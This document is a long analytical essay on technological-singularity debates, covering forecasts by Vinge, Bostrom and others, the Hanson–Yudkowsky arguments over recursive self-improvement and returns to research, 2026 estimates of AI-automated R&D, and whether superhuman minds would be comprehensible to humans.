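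The match with Vinge's symptom is still loose. Backpropagation uses calculus and doesn't resemble evolution or, as far as anyone knows, the way a brain learns. Conventional software still runs the training and connects the finished network to everything else. But people did stop specifying the most capable systems by hand, which was the important part of the prediction. This counts heavily against the Counterpoint as Vinge imagined it, in which large systems fail because no designer can manage their complexity. It doesn't show that training can make machines surpass people in every field.

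Vinge had listed other symptoms in 1993. He expected radical ideas to spread faster, and thought the time they took to become familiar had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might be losing his imagination with age. He also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work. In programming, for example, the autonomous agents that Demirer and colleagues studied work alone on assigned tasks, which no software of 1998 could do, but people still have to review and test much of what they produce, as in a mild version of Lanier's planet of helpdesks.

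### How the forecasts have done

| Forecast | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Bostrom: supercomputers reach the lower estimate of the brain's power | 2004–2008 | Correct |
| Bostrom: supercomputers reach the upper estimate | 2015–2024 | Correct |
| Moravec: cheap machines match the brain | 2020s | Correct for speed, not yet for memory |
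| *The Coming Technological Singularity*: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Joy: an intelligent robot is possible | By 2030 | Open |

The forecasts about hardware did well, but the only forecast about intelligence whose date has passed was wrong. Forecasters could extrapolate a long, steady trend in hardware. To predict intelligence, they had to guess how long the software would take once the hardware existed, without a trend to guide them.

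The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that enthusiasts had been promising this kind of machine within thirty years for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore wrote that he would be surprised if such a machine appeared before 2005 or after 2030. No machine yet surpasses the best people in practically every field, but just over four years remain, so his forecast has not been refuted. The systems of 2026 converse, write programs and carry out assigned work unsupervised, which makes them much closer to what he described than anything that existed in 2005.

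Bostrom was more cautious about dates than his paper's title suggests. The paper outlined a case for superintelligence within the first third of the century, but in a 2008 postscript he said he had not meant to deny that there was also a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. More shared the premise, and in 2002 he gave a range of 2020 to 2100 for the wider posthuman transition.

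If 2030 passes without a superhuman mind, Vinge will have been wrong about the date, as Good was. The premise itself would be doubtful if machines' abilities levelled off below those of the best people while developers kept adding computing power and improving their training methods for many years. Such a plateau would closely resemble Murphy's Counterpoint.

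## Does each gain in intelligence make the next one easier?

Machines that design better machines will cause an explosion only if the improvements keep coming faster. I. J. Good took this for granted, and Chalmers stated one form of the assumption explicitly in his proportionality thesis. Max More doubted it when he questioned whether human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave the simplest calculation in favour of an explosion, and Hanson collected much of the early evidence against one.

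### The recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" starts from computers that double in speed every two years while people do the research. In the version that Hanson quoted in Finney and colleagues, computers become equivalent to humans around 2035 and join the research. A group of them spends two years on the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so another two years' worth of work takes them only one year by the calendar. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

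2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

At the end of the fourth year, the formula gives an infinite speed.

A later version, which Papworth quotes, builds up to the premise in three sentences. They state that computing speed doubles every two years, that it doubles every two years of work, and that it doubles every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researcher experiences them. The first sentence describes a trend. The second adds that research causes the trend, and the third adds that a faster mind does the research proportionally faster. Yudkowsky also had to assume that every doubling takes the same amount of work, however many came before it.

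Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had published a similar calculation eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. His artificial researchers become cheaper and more numerous, and he described them with two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines, and starts at 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that x doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. As machines join the community, x rises faster, and each dollar then buys more machines.

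If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity in about 4.6 years. The explosion takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21.5 years with a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

Solomonoff did not expect a real infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He was least confident that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. Past declines had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

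Like Yudkowsky's calculation, Solomonoff's second equation is based on the premise that each doubling of x takes a fixed number of researcher-years, no matter how advanced the technology already is.

### When each doubling is harder than the last

To illustrate how much depends on that premise, suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. Yudkowsky's series is the case where k = 1. Neither he nor Hanson proposed this variation.

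| k | 1st doubling (years) | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | Time to infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.81 | 1.26 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | never |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.13 | 14.9 | never |

The machines work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes less time if the work it requires grows by a factor k of less than 2. In that case, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − k) years. When k is exactly 2, the doublings keep coming every two years, and when k is higher, each takes longer than the last. In Sandberg's equation, X′ = gX^φ, k corresponds to φ = 2 − log₂k, so growth is exponential when k is 2 and faster than exponential when k is lower.

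"Diminishing returns" can mean that each improvement takes more work than the last, or that it takes so much more work that faster machines can't make up for it. Only the second meaning rules out an intelligence explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that improvements can need more and more work while progress still speeds up in calendar time.

A fixed delay also rules out infinite speed. Suppose k is 1, but engineers need three months to manufacture each new generation, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, 0.75 years and so on, approaching three months. Speed eventually grows about sixteenfold a year, which is only exponential.

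### Hanson's evidence for falling returns

In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Hanson suggested that some believers in an explosion imagined a single engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. As he understood them, they assumed that greater intelligence speeds up all mental work and that each 1% gain is as hard as the last.

Suppose the first redesign takes a week. If the later ones need the same amount of thought, each takes about 1% less time than the last, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 weeks. But if each redesign needs 1% more thought than the one before, every redesign takes a week. If each needs 2% more, each takes longer than the last. A difference this small would be very hard to detect in advance.

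Hanson thought the task would get harder because people usually make the easiest improvements first. He gave four examples:

- Students learn, and also learn how to learn. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls.
- Factory workers become more productive with practice, but their improvement typically slows down.
- Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach. They rose steadily, without accelerating.
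- Computers and better communications had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, and this had not sped up Moore's law. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

The examples from schools and factories are the weakest because the improved ability doesn't feed back strongly into the process of improvement. A student's brain stays much the same, and workers who assemble radios faster don't use the extra speed to redesign themselves. Both examples do support the claim that easy gains come first. The feedback in the IQ example is also slight, since few people work on making people more intelligent.

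Moore's law is a much better test because engineers use computers to design computers. Hanson estimated that computing power had doubled every two years for half a century, which is 25 doublings. If k had been 2 throughout, the last doubling would have taken about 17 million times as much work as the first. The number of engineers grew far less than that. If we count only human work, k was far below 2, and the series would converge if machines took over the work.

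But the engineers also had much better tools. If a computer's contribution to the work grows in proportion to its speed, the total work per doubling may have risen nearly as fast as chip speed, and k could be close to 2. We can't tell which value fits the history of Moore's law without an estimate of how much of the design work the computers did.

Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from faster growth. If someone finds a way to complete certain calculations in half the time, one kind of production becomes cheaper and world output rises once, but growth then continues at its old rate unless other improvements follow. He allowed that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, and that more intelligence would make it larger. But this would have been happening for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect growth to accelerate faster than its historical trend.

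### The exchange of 18 September 1998

On 18 September, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the calculation. That morning, in a message titled *Singularity*, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" more precisely. He also objected to describing intelligence as some number of "times human power", since machines were already that many times faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring a thinker's intelligence by the income it could earn from solving real problems. This would give people a common scale, though it would also depend on what customers wanted.

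Half an hour later, Hanson called the recursive Moore's law the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he could not tell whose thinking was supposed to set the pace.

Hanson argued that the history of computing did not seem to fit the idea that the thinking of all humanity drives hardware progress. The human population had grown for a very long time while computer hardware did not improve. The population had also tripled since 1930, but hardware's doubling times had not shortened to match. If only the thinking of hardware researchers counted, their growing numbers should have shortened the doubling times over the previous half century. Hanson believed this had not happened either, though he asked whether anyone had the figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the time to the next hardware doubling.

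The point about numbers is a stronger objection to Solomonoff's model than to Yudkowsky's. Extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results, whereas one researcher who thinks twice as fast has neither problem. Solomonoff partly anticipated this objection in an afterthought to his paper, where he argued that the parts of one large machine could share everything they knew, while scientists have to communicate through speech and writing.

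Damien Sullivan, in reply to Hanson, objected to Yudkowsky's remark that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law. He pointed out that chips help to design their successors. He also thought it misleading to compare all the world's computing power with all human thought, since most human thought goes into things like seeing, hearing, talking and office politics. He wanted an estimate of how much thought an Intel engineer can put into chip design, compared with the power of the chips on the engineer's desk.

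Sullivan then sketched a "crude model" of the work, in which an unaided brain has to come up with possibilities, evaluate them and remember them. Paper took over much of the remembering, and computers were taking over much of the evaluation, which left people free to come up with ideas. He thought the next step was obvious but saw no reason for it to be explosive.

Sullivan was right that the loop already existed, but people were still part of it and limited its speed. If computers came up with the ideas as well, every stage would speed up with each new chip. So a long period of steady growth with people in the loop doesn't show what would happen without them. Growth still might not become explosive, since ideas might get harder to find faster than the machines improved.

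Yudkowsky, answering about an hour after Sullivan, described the calculation as an introduction to positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He also thought the scenario was too cautious because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and better thinking. He meant it to show that once technology can improve intelligence, the human record of progress is no longer a reliable guide. He added that anyone who works with positive feedback knows that it "vastly speeds things up" and tends to lead to extremes.

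In this reply, Yudkowsky dropped the numbers and gave no other rate of improvement, though Hanson had already complained that he could not tell how improvements in quality were supposed to accumulate. Yudkowsky had a good reason to care more about quality than speed, since a better idea can save a thousand years of work that a faster thinker would still have to do. But positive feedback doesn't always lead to extreme results. In Chalmers's example, each gain is half the one before, so the total gain stays limited.

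### Engelbart's tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from a much longer argument that the two had in late 2008. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

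He agreed that tools often help improve other tools, and that a group of them sometimes improves very fast. But he wrote that such bursts "usually run out quickly", and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He wanted the team to use its tools to make better tools, and he understood what those tools would look like long before most people did. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

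Hanson doubted that the result would have been very different if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. A good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would avoid this problem.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which the output of a process becomes an input to it. By this standard, Engelbart's loop was weak. A mouse makes it easier for an engineer to edit a design, but it doesn't make the engineer's brain any better at designing. An AI that rewrote itself would have a much stronger loop.

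Engelbart's team is only one case, and because it lost its funding, we can't tell how far its method would have gone. Hanson's point about small insights is more general. An AI could manage without a large community only if it could find most of those insights itself, and the dispute was about whether it could do so quickly.

### The return on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the argument into a question that evidence could answer. Investing in more or faster computers, or in better algorithms, produces more thinking, and he asked how much that thinking adds to the next round. He called this crucial quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment.

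Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which started running in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to less than one. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out slowly until the average reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down 28 minutes later.

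The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons that came out right away had produced the same average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The average determines whether the reaction keeps growing, and the delay strongly affects how fast it grows. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest the gain almost immediately, while one that needs better chips has to wait for a factory to make them.

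Yudkowsky described what might happen in three cases:

- **Well below one, the "intelligence fizzle".** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further gain. If an AI's gain is the natural logarithm of its effort, then 1,000 units of effort give a gain of 6.91. If the AI reinvests that gain, its next result is 6.915. In such a world, millions of geniuses would achieve only slightly more than one.
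- **Slightly above one, the "intelligence combustion".** The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AIs would join it gradually and raise its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Far above one, the "intelligence explosion".** People have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming or science in bigger or faster brains. An AI could, so it should improve much more quickly than people have.

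Yudkowsky based his argument for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

Natural selection did not become more intelligent as it produced more intelligent animals, so its rate of progress is some evidence of how hard it was to increase intelligence. But this evidence covers only the range up to human level, and steps that are easy for natural selection are not necessarily easy for an engineer. There may also be a selection effect, since only a species whose ancestors had kept getting more intelligent could ask how hard those gains were.

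Yudkowsky proposed that people on every side write down their curves for the return on gains in intelligence and check them against history. This answered Hanson's 1998 complaint better than the exchange itself had, but it left the return unmeasured, and Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise.

### Artificial intelligence as an AI researcher

AI research has since become the best place to look for that number, because AI systems now do some of that research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that better software is the most urgent case. A company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's co-authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

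The record of research by humans favours Hanson. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much the flow of new ideas grows when the stock of ideas grows by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. If the flow grows by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors indicates that it grows by well below 1% in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

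Improvements to software and AI algorithms also get harder to find when people do the research, according to studies including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025. But if AI systems do the research, each improvement enlarges the research workforce. Chan and colleagues use r, the "returns to research effort", to compare the growth of this workforce with the rate at which improvements get harder to find. After full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

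This is the same threshold as in the table of doublings. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, then k = 2^(1/r), so an r of 1 corresponds to a k of 2. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on AI progress to estimate r in three subfields, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. These correspond to values of k from about 1.8 down to 1.4. Each doubling would take 40–80% more work than the last, but progress would still accelerate.

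Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain.

A shortage of computing power could easily slow progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the historical data come from a period when it was growing very fast. Limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

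Training runs can also take three months or more, which would act like the fixed delay in manufacturing unless developers can keep improving a model after its main training. AI may help with only some parts of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that end when the other parts become the bottleneck.

### How strong the loop is now

Chan and colleagues mostly ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the feedback today. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and need three quantities:

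| Quantity | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, divided by growth in research effort | About 1, since both roughly triple each year |
| Rise in the index when algorithmic efficiency doubles | About 4.5 points |
| Rise in research productivity per point on the index | About 9% since early 2025, from a self-reported figure |

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. With the first two values, the loop sustains itself only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least about 15%. At 9% a point, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed for the loop to sustain itself.

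Chalmers's argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and this method avoids that difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to research on algorithms. Measuring capability on a different scale would change the step from algorithms to capability and the step from capability to research in opposite ways, so the strength of the whole loop would stay the same.

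The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the index's 16-point rise since February 2025, and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be 2–4% per point.

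The first row of the table is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. If research effort still tripled, the tenfold estimate would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, and the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and algorithms are not improving faster to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

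Judging by these figures, the loop is probably too weak today to keep accelerating by itself. But they are weak evidence about next year, because each further point seems to be more valuable than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the months up to August 2026. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its model's research decisions with those of human researchers, and by April 2026 the model did better 64% of the time.

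These are a company's figures about its own product, and most of them measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster the research goes. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between commits and releases could also exist inside an AI laboratory. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, because choosing what to try next is close to the part of the work that Sullivan left to people.

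### What measurement would settle it

Faster AI progress alone would not prove Yudkowsky right, because it could come from added staff and chips. Estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than triples annually. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up while the numbers of staff and chips stay constant.

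Companies could test this without stopping their own growth. They could randomly assign successive models to similar research teams, give each team the same computing power, and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Current studies mostly compare people who use AI with people who don't, but testing the feedback loop means comparing one model with a slightly better one. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, a model that scores one point higher would have to make the whole research process about 15% more productive.

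An experiment would also have to vary computing power separately from labour, to find out whether more AI researchers help when the number of experiments is fixed. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how much they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly their algorithms improve. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can properly calculate the return to research.

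One good result would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, since the easy improvements may run out. The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be several generations of AI in which each doubling of efficiency came sooner than the last, with the same staff and computing power. If each generation helped its researchers more but the doublings still took longer, Hanson would be right that the tasks get harder faster than the engineers get smarter.

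## Would a world of superhuman minds be beyond human understanding?

Vinge thought people living before the Singularity could not know what the world would be like afterwards, which gave him a reason to use the term even if the change turned out to be slow. Bostrom called this claim Unpredictability, and the 1998 commenters attacked it more than anything else Vinge had written.

### The opaque wall and the goldfish

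In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge returned to the science-fiction writers he had discussed in his 1983 column. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a posthuman age, as galactic ones once had.

Novelists work out what a character will do by imagining that they have the character's desires and knowledge. This fails when the character is much more intelligent than the novelist, because the character would think of things the novelist can't. Vinge compared our position to that of animals. When Kelly (1995) asked him in *Singular Visionary* what a singularity meant, he said the closest analogy was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He also liked to compare us to goldfish. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor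 Vinge* after Vinge's death, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

If the Singularity is a limit of understanding, minds different in kind from ours are the obvious possible cause. With faster rockets or a richer economy, people would still make the decisions, and we know roughly how people think. Vinge told Orban that only superhuman minds were likely to make progress too fast for people to understand. Most of the objections instead concern whether the arrival of such minds would be enough to make the future unknowable.

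One objection is that the future has always been unknowable. A July 1998 message to the Extropians list pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. If failing to foresee the next century were enough for a Singularity, there would have been many already, none of them caused by superintelligence. But someone from 1798 who woke up in 1898 could have learned how a telegraph worked. Vinge needs the stronger claim that humans could not understand a superhuman world even if they were in it and had it explained to them, just as a goldfish could not understand an interview held in the same room.

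### Language, computation and groups

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison wrongly assumed that intelligence is a single scale and that no creature can understand one much higher up. In his comment, he argued that the most important recent step in evolution was general language. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a very wide range of claims and those that can express only a few. Goldfish can't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People are capable of it, so Hanson saw no reason why someone couldn't explain a superhuman mind to us. He wrote that even some "really stupid" computer programs can take in almost anything if people explain it in enough detail.

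Damien Sullivan made a similar argument from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Sullivan thought that people seem able to act as universal computers. In that case, a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a fast processor differs from a slow one, or 16 megabytes of memory from 4 kilobytes. A computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, but Sullivan had seen no evidence of another such difference above the human level. He argued that even Yudkowsky's "Perceptual Transcend", a mind that finds all of human knowledge obvious, would discover new truths sooner than we would, but a broad-minded person might still be able to learn them.

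The words "given enough time and memory" matter a great deal. Suppose a mind thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and learning one of its results takes a hundredth of the thinking needed to find it. A person would then need ten years to learn what the mind discovered in one. The July message accepted this kind of difficulty and compared us to an old processor trying to break a code that a much newer one changes every day. The old processor would eventually succeed, but by then its answer would be out of date.

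A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. The prisoner in Searle's Chinese room follows every rule correctly but understands no Chinese. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program with pencil and paper might likewise reach the right output without knowing why it was right. So universality shows that we could copy the steps of a superhuman mind, but Sullivan needed to show that we could understand them.

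Hanson also made an argument that helps with the shortage of time and memory. He wrote that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but "humanity as a whole does not" have such a limit. Groups already understand things that none of their members do. For example, engineers can divide an airliner into parts that one person can understand and describe simply how the parts connect. An idea might not be so easy to divide. Sullivan allowed that there could be ideas whose parts we don't have the memory to hold together, and adding people to a group wouldn't give any one of them more memory.

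I think Hanson's and Sullivan's arguments make an absolute barrier to human understanding unlikely, but a practical one could remain. People could look for one by studying results that only a machine could find. If specialists learned to explain those results in their own words and use them in new problems, that would support Hanson. Vinge would have a better case if they could check every step but not say why the method worked.

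### Predicting without understanding

Hal Finney questioned the animal comparison by asking how badly animals really do at understanding us. In one of the messages in Finney and colleagues, he considered insects. They probably don't understand anything in our sense, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. But their instincts contain a model of the world, which a butterfly uses to find flowers and avoid predators. Finney thought this model worked reasonably well on people, at its own level of detail. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us. We might similarly predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

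Finney's argument refutes the claim that we could predict nothing, but it is less reassuring about the things people would most want to predict. An instinct that protects an animal from old human habits can fail completely against a new one. A cockroach avoids an approaching shoe because large moving objects have threatened its ancestors for millions of years, but it has no defence against a poison that a chemist invented last year. Vinge similarly told Orban that even Palaeolithic hunters must have seemed "preternaturally fast" to the animals around them, because they kept learning new ways of hunting.

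Michael Nielsen looked for predictions that would hold for any mind. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and said that predicting an event only requires judging some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, ruling out even a few possible futures is useful knowledge.

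Physics rules out some of them. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think no machine will ever do so. Nielsen's other example shows that we can discover such limits without new experiments. In 1982, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s.

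Mathematics sets limits too. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description stands for an enormous circuit, and the task is to find the circuit's output. Nielsen wrote that no computer, classical or quantum, can solve this efficiently, so even fairly small cases are out of reach in practice. (The proof covers ordinary computers. For quantum computers, the claim is a conjecture that most experts believe.)

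These limits apply however intelligent a machine is, but they exclude very little that matters to most people. Knowing that a superintelligence can't send messages into the past, for example, doesn't help predict whether it will leave us alone. Nielsen said he was not sure we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast. His argument works best against what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict. Even if technology does make all of that possible, we still have to find out what the laws allow.

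Bostrom thought people could predict much more, because they would create the superintelligences or become them. If the makers avoid a serious mistake, the superintelligence will have the values they gave it and the power to make the world fit those values. So a forecaster can ask which values influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom proposed that each plausible value defines a "track", a course of development that, once begun, leads to the world that best satisfies that value. He also expected superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever its values. If several superintelligences competed, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour.

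Bostrom acknowledged gaps in this method. Someone might know that a superintelligence wants as much pleasure as possible in the universe, but not know what physical arrangement would produce the most. We also might not be able to imagine what living in such a world would be like. Bostrom agreed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us, in this sense, as we are to goldfish, but he thought we could still usefully predict much of what they did. The larger uncertainty is whether the superintelligence's makers will manage to pass on their values. If they fail without noticing, predictions based on those values will be wrong.

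Bostrom also pointed out that Unpredictability means we can't know what the world will be like after the Singularity, not just that we know little about it. Someone who fully believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of any present action. This consequence is unwelcome, but the belief could still be true. The consequence does count against Vinge in particular, because his hope for a slower, safer transition would have had no grounds if nothing about the outcome was knowable.

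### Vinge's replies

Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He gave reasons for his intuition that we would not understand superhumans, but admitted that several assumed such minds would resemble distributed computer systems. He then fell back on his second proposition, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable". In reply to Nielsen, he recalled that he or one of his characters had once said that after the Singularity people might attain any goal that a human could state and measure. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain.

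Vinge also described a superhuman that would be fairly easy to imagine. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. The self-aware part of a person is probably a very small part of the mind, and we rely on the rest for many things, including creativity. A superhuman might have a conscious part not much deeper than ours that made decisions using the results of an enormously more complicated society of unconscious processes. It would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Sullivan thought companies already worked this way, because an ordinary human chief executive makes decisions based on far more preparation than any one person could do.

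This makes a superhuman easier to imagine, but not necessarily easier to understand. We could probably talk with its conscious part and follow what it told us. But the reasons for its decisions would lie mostly in unconscious processes, and the conscious part might know as little about those as people know about the source of their own hunches.

Along with his replies, Vinge included a 1996 essay that he said gave one "possible flavor of unknowability". He compared posthuman minds to bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, so the losers' solutions survive. He expected similar sharing among the merging and dividing minds he had described in 1993. Yet he also wrote there that such a world would be, "in a sense", beyond human knowing. Hanson had already noticed this inconsistency. He said that Vinge's fiction applied our present concepts of mind to very different creatures,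 and did it well, which is hard to reconcile with an opaque wall.

In his *Singularity* message of 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He found it "hard to object much" to the milder "qualitatively less understandable" and moved on to the question of timing. But the new phrase does not specify how much less we would understand. It covers everything from a world that experts could follow with difficulty to one that nobody could follow at all.

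Vinge later used stronger wording. After he retired from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the Singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more inclined than most people to think we couldn't see past it.

### A horizon that moves

Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon exists only for an observer, can be approached from many different points, and keeps moving away. Chislenko thought that most people already could not understand what drives progress, since growth now depended on complicated interactions between ideas and technical systems that nobody could model properly. A future of smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present already did.

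Michael Lorrey's receding horizon, mentioned earlier, was part of a similar account. In Finney and colleagues, he drew progress as a rising curve with the observer always at the point marked "human". He thought some people alive in 1998 would find the civilisation growing up around the Internet superhumanly incomprehensible. Damien Broderick joked in reply that this must be why those people used such awe-struck terms as "geek" and "nerd".

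This objection is as old as Vinge's use of the word. Vinge told Orban that when he used "singularity" on the 1982 panel, Hans Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec expected the transition to be smooth for anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve", he said, and he expected to see clearly what was going on. Sullivan made the same objection in his comment. He could believe that progress would bewilder people who stood still, but not that it would bewilder the people causing it.

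Vinge answered on 19 September that the person who arrives may not be the one who set out. One of his examples was an embryo that becomes a child. Another was distributed computer systems, in which processes constantly change. If some of those processes were as powerful as a human mind, he found it hard to say that "us" would still refer to anything that had moved along to better things.

Talking with Kelly, Vinge had compared a person to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water quite blue, and a little blue is still visible when the bath is poured into a swimming pool, but eventually it is like emptying the thimble into the Atlantic. Vinge said that growing a million times larger was "beginning to sound like death". Kelly replied that it sounded like birth, and Vinge answered that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly.

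Chislenko had felt the same threat, which he called "death forward" because changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement. He proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. If he was right, the mind that understands the posthuman world may be a continuation of ours.

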